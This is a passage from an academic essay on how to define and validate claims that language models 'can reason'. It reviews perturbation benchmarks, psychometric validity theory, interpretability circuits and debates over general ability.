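4. Check each output with a test for trying that was fixed in advance, and discard the outputs that fail it.
5. If there is a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining items, conclude that it can do X. If there is none, conclude that it cannot.

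The fourth step can raise a score as well as lower it. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 addition questions correctly, but 35 of its answers, 20 of them correct, change when the tester rewords the question. The tester counts only the other 65 answers as attempts. Of those, 60 are correct, so the model's success rate when "trying" is 92 percent, compared with an ordinary score of 80 percent.

If the 20 discarded successes were lucky or memorized, the tester was right to discard them. But the model may also lose track of the numbers whenever the wording is unusual, in which case the protocol has reclassified a weakness as a failure to try. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by warning testers not to rely on the result when a model tries on only a narrow range of items. A tester could also reduce misunderstanding by reporting both that the model attempted 65 percent of the items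 and that 92 percent of its attempts were correct.

### Prompts that supply the answer

Harding and Sharadin want testers to use the best prompt for each model, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. The phrase "some set of background conditions" seems to let testers cheat by finding a prompt that does the task for the model. To rule out prompts that supply an answer for the model to repeat, Harding and Sharadin rely on the condition about trying.

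This works for the prompt about 57. However, they also define a prompting strategy as any rule for turning a test item into an input, and such a rule could add up the two numbers and write the sum into the prompt. When the tester replaces 23 with 24, the supplied answer then changes from 57 to 58. A model that only copies will give a new answer when the numbers change and the same answer when only the wording changes, so it passes both parts of the test. To catch it, the tester has to change the supplied answer and leave the question alone. If the prompt now supplies 61 and the model outputs 61, it was copying. The definition can therefore exclude this kind of cheating, but only if the tester thinks to vary the supplied answer separately from the question.

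Prompts that supply part of an answer are harder to judge. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures how well a model does a task that depends on earlier steps when it is given no help, correct answers to those steps, or false answers to them. If the model does badly without help but well with correct answers, it has difficulty with the earlier steps.

In the insurance case, a model might miss the error when the analyst only asks it to check the price, but work out the right correction when told that customers used to pay a larger share of each loss. The second result would show that the model can adjust a claim count for a known change, but not that it can find the error, because the analyst already identified it in the prompt. An analyst who knew enough to write that prompt would have little need for the model.

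Harding and Sharadin allow for narrower claims about what a model can do in a particular deployment. To test one, the tester holds fixed whatever the user will not or cannot change, and uses only questions and perturbations that could come up in practice. This can make a claim easier or harder to satisfy. For example, an auction house that handles only vases Kevin has memorized could sensibly employ him to detect forgeries, although he has no general ability to do so.

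### Capability and propensity

A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Developers often train a model on human judgments of its answers so that it refuses harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training usually leaves the capability in place and makes the model less likely to try. One sign is that the right prompt or a little further training often brings the harmful outputs back. A content filter that blocked every harmful output would also leave the model's capability intact, although the model and filter together would lack it.

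They admit that perfect training would be a problem for their definition. If no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say that the model could no longer produce any. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest requiring that an attempt be practically available to the model, which they measure by how likely the model is to produce text that counts as an attempt.

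Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, draw the line between capability and propensity mathematically. A standard model from psychological testing gives the chance of success on an item as

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's level of capability, *b* is the difficulty of the item and *a* sets how sharply the chance of success rises. The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*x*) climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when θ = *b*. A higher capability therefore never lowers the chance of success. With a propensity, both too little and too much can cause failure, so they multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit *l* and one falling at an upper limit *u*:

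*P* = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

The factor *A* scales the result so that its peak is 1.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model takes the third option and a very cautious one takes the first, so both earn less on average than they would from the second option, even if they can do the multiplication. They pushed six families of models toward and away from traits such as caution, and predicted success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

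The insurer's analyst also depends on a propensity. A model may be able to spot an outdated claim count when asked where the figures come from, but tend to check only the multiplication when asked to "check this price". The dispositional reading counts this model as capable because it can spot the error under the right prompt, but an analyst who only asks it to check the price will still set the wrong premium.

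### What perturbation tests have found

Researchers were changing test items to expose shortcuts long before Harding and Sharadin gave the practice this interpretation. One of their examples is a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues of BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT did well on tests of natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Three rules of thumb explained most of its success. One rule was to accept a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premise. By that rule, "the lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "the judge thanked the lawyer". When McCoy and colleagues wrote items on which the rules give the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

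This failure shows that BERT's capability was narrower than it seemed and that the original tests were poor, because a model could do well on them by matching words instead of making inferences. BERT may have learned this shortcut because its training examples didn't require anything better, but it still gives wrong answers when the shortcut fails.

The best-known experiment of this kind on mathematics is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 variants. They tested 25 models, and 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their scores on the variants. GPT-4o scored almost as well on the variants as on the originals. Scores varied more when the numbers changed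 than when only the names did.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell for every model, by more than 65 percent for Phi-3-mini. The researchers hypothesized that language models do not reason logically but try to reproduce steps from their training data.

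Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dispute the first part of this evidence. They retested 20 of the open models, treating the variants of a question as related, which is the same correction that the ten task families needed. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change between the originals and the variants. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. After allowing for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

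The causes of failure also seemed to differ. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, no longer did significantly worse on the variants when it could write a short program and leave the calculation to a computer. That suggests its weakness was in arithmetic, not in working out what to calculate. For two other models, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the models were repeating learned patterns.

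A result that is not significant leaves open whether there was a drop, because 100 questions were too few to establish one. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the originals, but they all answered the same questions, so the originals may just have had easier numbers, which would help every model. For many of these models, then, the experiment with changed names and numbers was a poor test of whether they could reason.

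The critique does not cover the kiwi problems, which are stronger evidence. For these problems, Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, taken either from versions of the same question without the extra clause or from other questions with irrelevant clauses. Most of the loss remained for the models they highlighted, although some weaker models improved a great deal with examples of the same question. School problems usually state only numbers that matter, so using every number is a reasonable convention, but the remaining loss suggests that the highlighted models were not just following it. Harding and Sharadin's protocol requires trying other prompts before judging, and these results make a narrower capability the most likely explanation for the models that did not recover.

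The later *GSM-SEM* (2026) tests newer models and changes the meaning of GSM8K problems more deeply. Where the variants keep the original figures and calculations, larger numbers cannot explain the results. All 14 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5, did significantly worse on the variants, and the losses tended to grow as the text moved further from the original. But a significant loss can be small, and a model that drops a few points on reworded school problems can still solve such problems. This suggests that its capability depends somewhat on the scenario.

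*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested models on progressively stronger changes to the same 100 questions. Its 4,473 tests fall into seven groups, such as paraphrases, spelling errors, irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions, each with five levels of strength. A model "collapses" at the first level where its accuracy falls below 80 percent of its starting score. For a model that starts at 95 percent, the threshold is 76 percent.

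The four models, from 2024 and 2025, did not share every weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled irrelevant material well but GPT-4o-mini did not, so the weakness that the kiwi problem exposed is not common to all language models. The performance of all four collapsed when instructions conflicted. They also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer when they should have pointed out the problem.

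These last two results depend on who decides which changes are irrelevant. Golsefid used a language model to judge whether each change preserved the meaning of the problem, and counted added commands to ignore or override the task as changes that should not affect the answer. But a command to do something else arguably gives the model a different task, much as "Whatever I ask, output 57" does. If a model obeys the command, that shows a propensity to follow the latest order but little about the model's arithmetic. The results with impossible premises could also reflect a propensity to answer whatever is asked. A tester could check this by asking the same models directly whether the premise is possible.

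Harding and Sharadin answer that relevance depends on the capability and on where people will use the model. They concede that for some capabilities, such as translation, almost any change to the wording is relevant. In the insurance case, a passing remark that customers used to pay more of each loss resembles the remark about small kiwis, but it changes the answer. A model that learned to ignore every such remark would do better on the kiwi problem but worse at pricing the insurance.

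In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to separate following an instruction from continuing familiar text. They described invented languages to GPT-4o, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, without giving examples of correct output, and collected 50 outputs per rule. They ran Qwen3 with and without a mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering.

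One set of prompts tested whether models merely repeat what they have just read. Listing rare English letter pairs such as "qw" in the prompt was not enough to make GPT-4o use them often. The pairs made up none of the typical output when the prompt just asked for an ordinary story, and 0.2 percent when it also listed them. When the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, they made up 57 percent.

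The hardest task required models to follow about 17 rules to translate into symbols that did not appear in the prompt. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match in short character sequences, Qwen3 with written-out reasoning reached a median of 0.65 and occasionally matched the answer key exactly. GPT-4o reached 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored zero. Zimmerman and colleagues caution that failure at this task cannot show whether a model had no grasp of the rules or could not produce the unfamiliar symbols.

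Qwen3's results support that caution, because with written-out reasoning switched off, the same network did no better than GPT-4o. Anyone who had tested it only in that mode would have concluded that it could not do the task. The other models were tested with three wordings of each prompt and one group of settings, a small sample of the conditions that Harding and Sharadin's definition covers, so their failures are weak evidence that they lack the capability. A defender of the parrot view could reply that a few exact matches from one model do not show general reasoning. Zimmerman and colleagues agree, and claim only to have refuted the strong version of that view, that superficial word patterns explain everything models do.

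### One way of testing at a time

Harding and Sharadin define every ability relative to the test method the tester chose in the first step. They say that Kevin's passing a test with Yuan dynasty vases is evidence about his ability with Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough, but their definition sets no threshold for similarity. Mathematics tested by contests and mathematics tested by pricing sheets are therefore separate abilities, much as they were separate concepts for Bridgman.

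Calling contests and pricing sheets two tests of mathematical reasoning does not solve this problem, because it assumes that moving from one to the other makes no difference, and the analyst wanted to know whether it does.

Moving from a contest problem to a very different task in small steps doesn't help either. A tester might change the names, then the scenario, then add documents, and finally hide the error in the source of a figure. Each step may look harmless, but the losses can add up. When Cao and colleagues retold contest problems as practical scenarios, GPT-5's score fell in the first retelling and again in the second. To find out where a model starts to fail, a tester has to test it at each stage.

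The definition also counts models as equally capable when they succeed in different ways. Suppose one program adds two-digit numbers by the method children learn at school, carrying the one, and another looks up the answer in a stored table of all 8,100 pairs. Both programs respond to changes in the numbers and ignore the wording of the question, so both pass the test for trying, and both always succeed. Harding and Sharadin accept this kind of result. They say that if Kevin had memorized every Ming vase, it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries. But only the first program can use its method to add three-digit numbers, because the table has no entries for them.

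## Capability as an underlying cause of test scores

If a capability is the underlying cause of a test score, then a program that adds by carrying the one and a program that looks up sums have different capabilities even if they score the same, because they get their answers by different methods. Likewise, a high score on a reasoning test doesn't show that a model can reason unless the model got that score by reasoning.

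Because psychologists also infer attributes such as intelligence and anxiety from scores, they have disagreed since the 1950s about what makes a test a test of a particular attribute, such as reasoning.

### Cronbach and Meehl's network of laws

An employer can justify giving applicants a block-sorting test by comparing their scores with how well they later do the job, even if block sorting itself doesn't matter to the employer. A school can justify a spelling test by drawing the words from the list that pupils had to learn. Neither method works for a test of anxiety, because there is no agreed measure to compare the scores with and no agreed list to draw questions from. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed a way to justify tests of such attributes, which they called constructs.

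Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no such relation.) This justifies using X to predict sweating but does not show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition, which would also make failure upsetting. So they added more results. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. Anxiety would explain this pattern well, but ambition would not.

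They called the theory behind such a pattern a nomological network, a system of laws that connect constructs to each other and to what people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so very different tests can measure the same construct. For example, physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room differently, but they treat both as temperature because one theory covers them. Bridgman would have counted two concepts because the measurements differ.

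Correlations can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores does not reflect creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that calls for creativity, the share that does reflect creativity has a tentative lower limit of 36 percent and an upper limit of 84 percent.

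Cronbach and Meehl wanted constructs partly to make predictions about new situations. A counselor often has to predict how someone will act in circumstances that nobody has compared with test X, and can rely only on what psychologists know about anxiety in general. The insurer's analyst is in the same position.

The accuracy of such a forecast depends on the network. Cronbach and Meehl describe a researcher who finds that scores for vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities correlate, and who concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then scores on a test in which people arrange blocks after watching mimed instructions also correlate with the others. The researcher's theory was reasonable and fitted all the earlier results, but it was wrong about the next test.

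To justify "this model can reason" in this way, researchers would have to predict which task scores should correlate, which other capabilities should accompany reasoning and which should be unrelated to it, then test those predictions on many models. They should also look at the effects of training. Cronbach and Meehl adopted the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's rule that a test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching that raises pupils' scores also improves their schoolwork, and a poor one if only the scores improve. A developer who trains a model on benchmark-like problems is coaching it, so the same check applies.

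### Messick and Kane on justified inferences

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick (1995) argued that validity is a property of the meaning of test scores and the decisions people base on them, including the social effects of those decisions, rather than of the test itself. The same scores can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

Messick described two main ways an interpretation of test scores can fail. The test may leave out part of the construct. Olympiad problems, for example, don't test whether someone can judge where a figure came from. The scores may also depend on something outside the construct. A science test written in difficult prose gives poor readers scores that are too low, and a reading passage that some pupils already know gives those pupils scores that are too high. Similarly, leaked questions make a language model's scores too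 high, and an awkward answer format can make them too low.

Whether a skill falls outside the construct depends on how broadly people define the construct. Messick pointed out that skill in communicating mathematics may be irrelevant to "mathematical knowledge" but is part of what an American teachers' council called "mathematical power". The actuarial case questions, on which GPT-5.5 did much worse than on standard calculations, raise the same issue because they came with long company documents. If "reasoning" does not include handling long documents, some of that loss may be unrelated to reasoning. But the whole loss counts against a claim that the model can check an insurer's prices, because handling the documents is part of that job.

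In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) asks test users to write out the argument that leads from the test responses to their final claim, including every assumption, and then to judge whether it is complete and plausible. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this approach to benchmarks in four steps: state the inference, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to fit the evidence.

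"This model can reason" is too vague for the first step. The analyst might replace it with "this model will notice when the claims figures come from years with different terms", and then find that contest scores offer almost no evidence for it. That is useful to know, but Kane's approach only evaluates the connection the analyst proposes between contests and insurance. It doesn't include a definition of reasoning, so the analyst can't use it to determine whether both kinds of task require reasoning.

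### Borsboom's two conditions

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A correlation between the attribute and the scores, however high, is not enough to meet the second condition. In a storm, for example, louder thunder goes with brighter lightning because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge. But a microphone that records the thunder does not measure the brightness of the lightning, because the brightness does not cause the sound.

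On this view, a test either measures the attribute or does not, and its accuracy is a separate matter. Borsboom and colleagues wanted researchers to study how an attribute affects scores rather than how it relates to other attributes. In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues keep this causal requirement and object to current guidelines that also judge validity by interpretations unrelated to measurement.

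For capability to be a cause of test scores, it is enough that differences in capability cause differences in scores. Borsboom defends this claim about intelligence and IQ scores across people, but not the claim that one person's intelligence causes that person's score. Similarly, differences in reasoning might explain why some models outscore others, even if no single part of any model produces its answers to reasoning questions. The insurer's analyst has one model and needs the stronger claim that something in it produced its contest answers and will also operate on a pricing sheet. Comparisons between models can't establish that without evidence about how this one works.

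### Freiesleben's argument for the network

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the three accounts and recommends Cronbach and Meehl's for language models. The argument is roughly this:

1. People who hear that a model can reason understand "reason" as they would for a person, and expect a range of related abilities. Researchers who use the word therefore need an account of what it means and how to test for it.
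2. The causal account requires capabilities to exist inside the model, and nobody has shown this for complex ones like reasoning.
3. The accounts of Messick and Kane help people justify what they conclude from scores, but do little to explain what a capability is.
4. The network account explains what a capability is through its relations to tasks and other capabilities, without requiring it to exist inside the model.
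5. So the network account is the best one available for language models.

Freiesleben supports the second premise with interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks. This research has found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for reasoning. A defender of the causal account could accept this and stop making capability claims about models. Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, because such claims are useful for describing and predicting what models do. The defender could instead define a capability as just a pattern of behavior. But doing well on one kind of task does not cause a model to do well on another, so this would reduce the causal account to a network of correlations.

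The third premise has some support from Kane, who accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network behind them. The fourth is more open to dispute. Borsboom and colleagues argued that psychological theories are too sparse to identify a construct by its relations. If intelligence is defined as whatever correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behavior, many other attributes fit the definition. Freiesleben replies that psychologists have small networks because it is hard to test the same people on many things, whereas anyone can run the same model on more benchmarks. More benchmarks help only if some of them distinguish the rival attributes, and none will if those attributes rise and fall together in every existing model.

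The best-known objection is that correlation is not causation. Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so a network must at least fit the data to be right. Freiesleben adds that even if no such structure exists, the fit partly justifies describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology.

The first part of the reply is nearly right. Cronbach and Meehl noted an exception: two tests of the same construct can correlate weakly if a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. A bigger problem is that a necessary condition may not be enough for the purpose. Among schoolchildren, foot size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. A network containing this correlation would fit data from thousands of children and help predict how well the next child reads. It would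 be useless for adults, because age no longer links foot size to reading ability among them.

Developers keep changing how they train models, so the next model may differ from earlier ones as adults differ from children. The second part of Freiesleben's reply does not address this problem, because it concerns which words people may use, not how long the correlations will last. The network account gives the analyst a reasonable basis for predictions about models built much like those already tested. Knowing what causes the correlations would also help the analyst judge whether they will hold for a model built differently.

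### Whether a human network fits a model

Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. Its bottom layer consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The middle layer consists of broad capabilities, including reasoning, and the top layer is a single general ability. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task and take a weighted average of the relevant results as a reasoning score. They would then check across many models whether this score follows the pattern the theory predicts for people, rising with working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and being unrelated to emotional intelligence.

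Starting from a theory of human cognition keeps "reasoning" close to its usual meaning. Freiesleben accepts that models may differ from humans, and cites studies suggesting that some models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. When theory and data conflict, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because researchers are only beginning to validate them properly. That is a sensible first step, but it could also lead researchers to dismiss evidence that the theory does not fit models. If several independently built tests of working memory gave consistent results that were still unrelated to reasoning scores, the theory would be more likely to be wrong than the tests.

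Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones for it. They point out that a heart monitor attached to a robot arm might give a reading, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. Psychologists choose and score test items using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and the items may work differently for anything outside it. The trait a test is meant to measure may not apply to AI either, since psychologists derived the concept from the behavior of people with bodies and social lives.

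They express the idea with a standard equation for the score on one item:

*X* = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the attribute, α is a baseline and ε is noise. The loading λ measures how strongly the item reflects the attribute. A test has measurement invariance if people and models with the same ξ would have the same distribution of scores. Without it, the same score can mean different things for a person and a model.

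The worked example is a personality questionnaire item that is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. Respondents rate how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring these loadings shows that open-mindedness accounts for 36 percent of the variation in the people's answers and about 6 percent of the variation in GPT-4's.

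One weakness of this comparison is that the human figure comes from differences between 470 people, while the model figure comes from chance differences between 100 runs of one model. A single person who took the test 100 times might also produce an unusual loading. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. They also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. The test is a personality questionnaire, so it offers little direct evidence about tests of reasoning.

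Sühr and colleagues' point that some tests are too easy to pass applies beyond personality questionnaires. Their questionnaire uses a scale from 1 to 5 and reverses the scoring of some items, so that agreeing with them gives a low score. A model that always answers "agree a little", a 4, scores 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reversed ones, which averages 3 if half the items are reversed. Average human scores on the various traits run from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model looks like a typical person without having any personality. A model cannot solve hard mathematics problems this way, but it can answer them correctly if it has already seen the answers. Following Meehl, Sühr and colleagues recommend tests that a false theory would probably fail.

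A human network is therefore a source of hypotheses about models, which researchers still have to test. As Sühr and colleagues also point out, AI researchers can change a model's parameters, training data or input and see whether its scores change as the theory predicts, which psychologists can rarely do with people.

### Mechanisms that several tasks share

Interpretability researchers make such changes to individual parts of a network. In a typical experiment, they run a model on two prompts that need different answers, copy the output of one component from the first run into the second, and see whether the second answer changes. The components that matter for a task make up its circuit. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. If two tasks share a circuit, that is a reason to expect a model that does well on one to do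 well on the other.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2023) compares the circuits, or sets of internal components, that GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, uses for two simple tasks. In the first, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. In the second, the prompt describes several objects of different colors and asks for the color of one of them. About 78 percent of the attention heads in the circuits were common to both tasks.

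The model always preferred the right name in the first task but gave the right color only 49.6 percent of the time in the second. Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four attention heads to make the color circuit behave more like the name circuit, and color accuracy rose to 93.7 percent. This is good evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism, because the researchers used what they knew about one to repair the other. But sharing most of a mechanism does not guarantee that performance will transfer, since the model used most of the same heads in both tasks before the repair and still got about half the colors wrong.

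Researchers have found different kinds of mechanisms for arithmetic. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues examined neurons in several open models as they did short sums. Many of the important neurons worked as simple rules of thumb. For example, a neuron might become active when one of the numbers or the result fell within a certain range, and then make answers that fit more likely. No single rule gave the right answer, but together they accounted for most of the models' accuracy. The models were neither using a general method like the one children learn nor simply recalling memorized sums.

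In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the three mid-sized models they studied represented each number as a position on a kind of spiral. The spiral winds at several rates at once, including one turn every ten numbers and one every hundred. To add two numbers, the models appeared to combine the two positions, much as turning the hand of a clock adds hours. Altering the spiral also affected the models' answers in subtraction, and to some extent in multiplication and division, so the models use one representation for several kinds of calculation.

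The two results may be compatible, since neurons that respond to ranges or last digits could carry out the turning. But they suggest different things about transfer, because a collection of rules for particular ranges might fail on numbers outside those ranges, while a general way of combining positions could extend beyond them.

Work that Anthropic published in 2025 shows the widest reuse across contexts. Its researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer, and another works out the last digit, using a feature (a pattern of activity with an identifiable meaning) for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature was active in texts that contained no written sum. In one, the model had to supply the publication year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, which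 means adding 36 to 1959. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, however, the model described carrying the one, so a model's own account of its method is poor evidence of the method it used.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests whether attention heads chosen with symbolic prompts also matter when the prompts are in ordinary language. It compares them with an equal number of heads chosen with ordinary-language prompts. The heads chosen with symbolic prompts influenced the answers in ordinary language, which supports partial reuse. But both versions of the task require a yes-or-no answer, so they may share only the step of giving the answer and not the weighing of evidence before it. The paper also cautions against assuming that reuse will or won't occur in a new setting.

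De Varda and colleagues (2026) study whether the overlap between circuits predicts how accurately a model solves arithmetic problems written in digits and in words. If overlap predicted accuracy across many kinds of task, an analyst could learn something about a model's accuracy on a new kind of work by examining its circuits, before collecting any scores.

### What would count as finding reasoning

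Anyone who claims to have found a model's capacity to reason would first need to show that the same components produce success on tasks that differ in subject and in the form of the answer. The tests could start with a logic puzzle, a planning problem and a search for an error in a document. If the tasks were too similar, the shared components might only be processing the question or selecting a yes-or-no answer.

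Disabling those components should also lower scores on all of these tasks without affecting abilities that need little reasoning, such as naming capital cities. If the components handle something that every task needs, like grammar, disabling them will lower performance on every task, and researchers will learn nothing specific about reasoning. Finally, the state of the mechanism should predict success on a family of tasks that researchers did not use to find it. This condition matters most for transfer, because a mechanism identified from a set of tasks will naturally fit those tasks.

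The results so far meet these conditions only in part. Merullo and colleagues studied two tasks in which the model only has to pick out a word already in the prompt. The other findings concern short calculations, and the model uses Anthropic's feature in varied contexts but only for one pair of last digits. These experiments were also about how a model produces one short answer. When a model reasons in writing for thousands of tokens, with a harness that runs code and sends its work back for repair, success may depend on how the steps fit together, which a circuit for a single step would do little to explain.

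Instead of a single mechanism, a model might use many methods to succeed on reasoning tests, each of which works on its own range of problems, as Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic. On the causal reading, the model would then have many narrow capabilities, and its success with one method would be weak evidence that it could do tasks that need another. In the insurance case, a mechanism for arithmetic that works across contexts would give the analyst reason to trust the model's multiplication, but not to expect it to notice an outdated claim count.

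## What correlations between benchmarks show about general ability

Researchers have traced mechanisms inside models for only a few narrow tasks, but they have benchmark scores for thousands of models. A model that scores higher than others on one benchmark usually does so on other benchmarks too. If a single general ability produces this pattern, a high score on contest mathematics is evidence of that ability, and the insurer's analyst has some reason to expect the model to do well on pricing sheets too.

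In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests also correlate positively, and proposed that one general intelligence, *g*, explains why. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that *g* can mean either a statistic, the single dimension that best summarizes a set of scores, or a cause, a capacity that makes the scores correlate. Analysts can calculate the statistic from any table of scores, but they hope to find the cause.

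### One ability or a thousand

Suppose researchers rescale the scores on each benchmark so that, across models, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. On the one-factor model, which follows Spearman's idea, a language model's scores on two benchmarks are

*x* = *ag* + *e*

*y* = *bg* + *f*

Here *g* is the model's general ability, on the same scale. The loadings *a* and *b* set how strongly each benchmark reflects *g*. The terms *e* and *f* cover everything else, such as special skills and luck, and are unrelated to *g* and to each other.

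On this scale, the correlation between the two benchmarks is the average of *xy* across models. Multiplying out *xy* gives *abg*² and three other terms, which average to zero because each contains the product of two unrelated quantities. The average of *g*² is 1, so the correlation is *ab*. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

With four or more benchmarks, data can contradict this model. If the model is right, then however four benchmarks are split into two pairs, multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same product. Suppose the loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first two benchmarks correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42, which gives a product of about 0.302. Pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives correlations of 0.63 and 0.48, which have the same product. Real scores that pass this check are consistent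 with a single underlying ability, but they don't prove that there is one.

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, saw as early as 1914 that the data did not require this conclusion (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009, *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*). In his model there is no general ability, only many small elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random sample of them.

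To apply this to AI, imagine 1,000 small skills that vary independently, so that knowing how good a model is at one skill tells us nothing about the others. One benchmark uses each skill with probability *p*, another uses each with probability *q*, and a model's score is the sum of its levels on the skills used. The correlation follows in three steps, where *N* is the number of skills and each skill has a variance of 1:

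1. The benchmarks use about *pN* and *qN* skills. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have variances of *pN* and *qN*.
2. About *pqN* skills are common to both benchmarks. Only these make the two scores rise and fall together, so the covariance is *pqN*.
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, or *pqN* ÷ (√(*pN*) × √(*qN*)), which simplifies to √(*pq*).

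With shares of 0.81 and 0.64, the benchmarks use 810 and 640 skills and have about 518 in common. Their correlation is 518 ÷ √(810 × 640), or 0.72, the same as in the one-factor model.

The same result holds for other numbers. Since √(*pq*) equals √*p* × √*q*, a benchmark that uses a share *p* of the skills has the same correlations as one with a loading of √*p* on a general ability. A table of such benchmarks therefore also passes the check on pairs, apart from small chance deviations. In the example, the number of skills in common would usually be within 12 of 518, which changes the correlation by less than 0.02. *Measuring mental capacity*, a later comparison of the two models, calls them statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

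The two explanations also imply different things about transfer. If a developer raises *g*, scores rise on every benchmark with a positive loading on *g*. If there are only small skills and the developer improves 50 that contest problems use, scores on another task rise only to the extent that it uses those skills. Checking an insurer's prices might use many of them or none, and the correlations among existing benchmarks would be the same either way.

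Thomson's model has its own difficulties. If two tests use equal shares of all skills, their correlation equals that share, so two benchmarks that correlate at 0.73 must each use 73 percent of all skills. That is a lot for tests as different as writing proofs and operating a web browser. Tredoux (2025) argues in *A gaggle of g's* that the model is purely illustrative and restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. According to Tredoux, Thomson disavowed any claim that the model described how the mind physically works.

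These are good reasons not to adopt the model as a theory of minds or of language models. But as an illustration, it is enough to refute the claim that only a single ability could produce such correlations. The large shares are needed only because the model treats every skill as independent. If something outside the language models, such as a developer's budget, raises many skills together, tests with little in common can correlate strongly.

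*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes another alternative, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. For example, a larger vocabulary helps a child reason, and better reasoning helps the child learn words. The model uses equations that ecologists use to describe species that benefit from each other. If every ability helps every other equally, the model produces exactly the same pattern of correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

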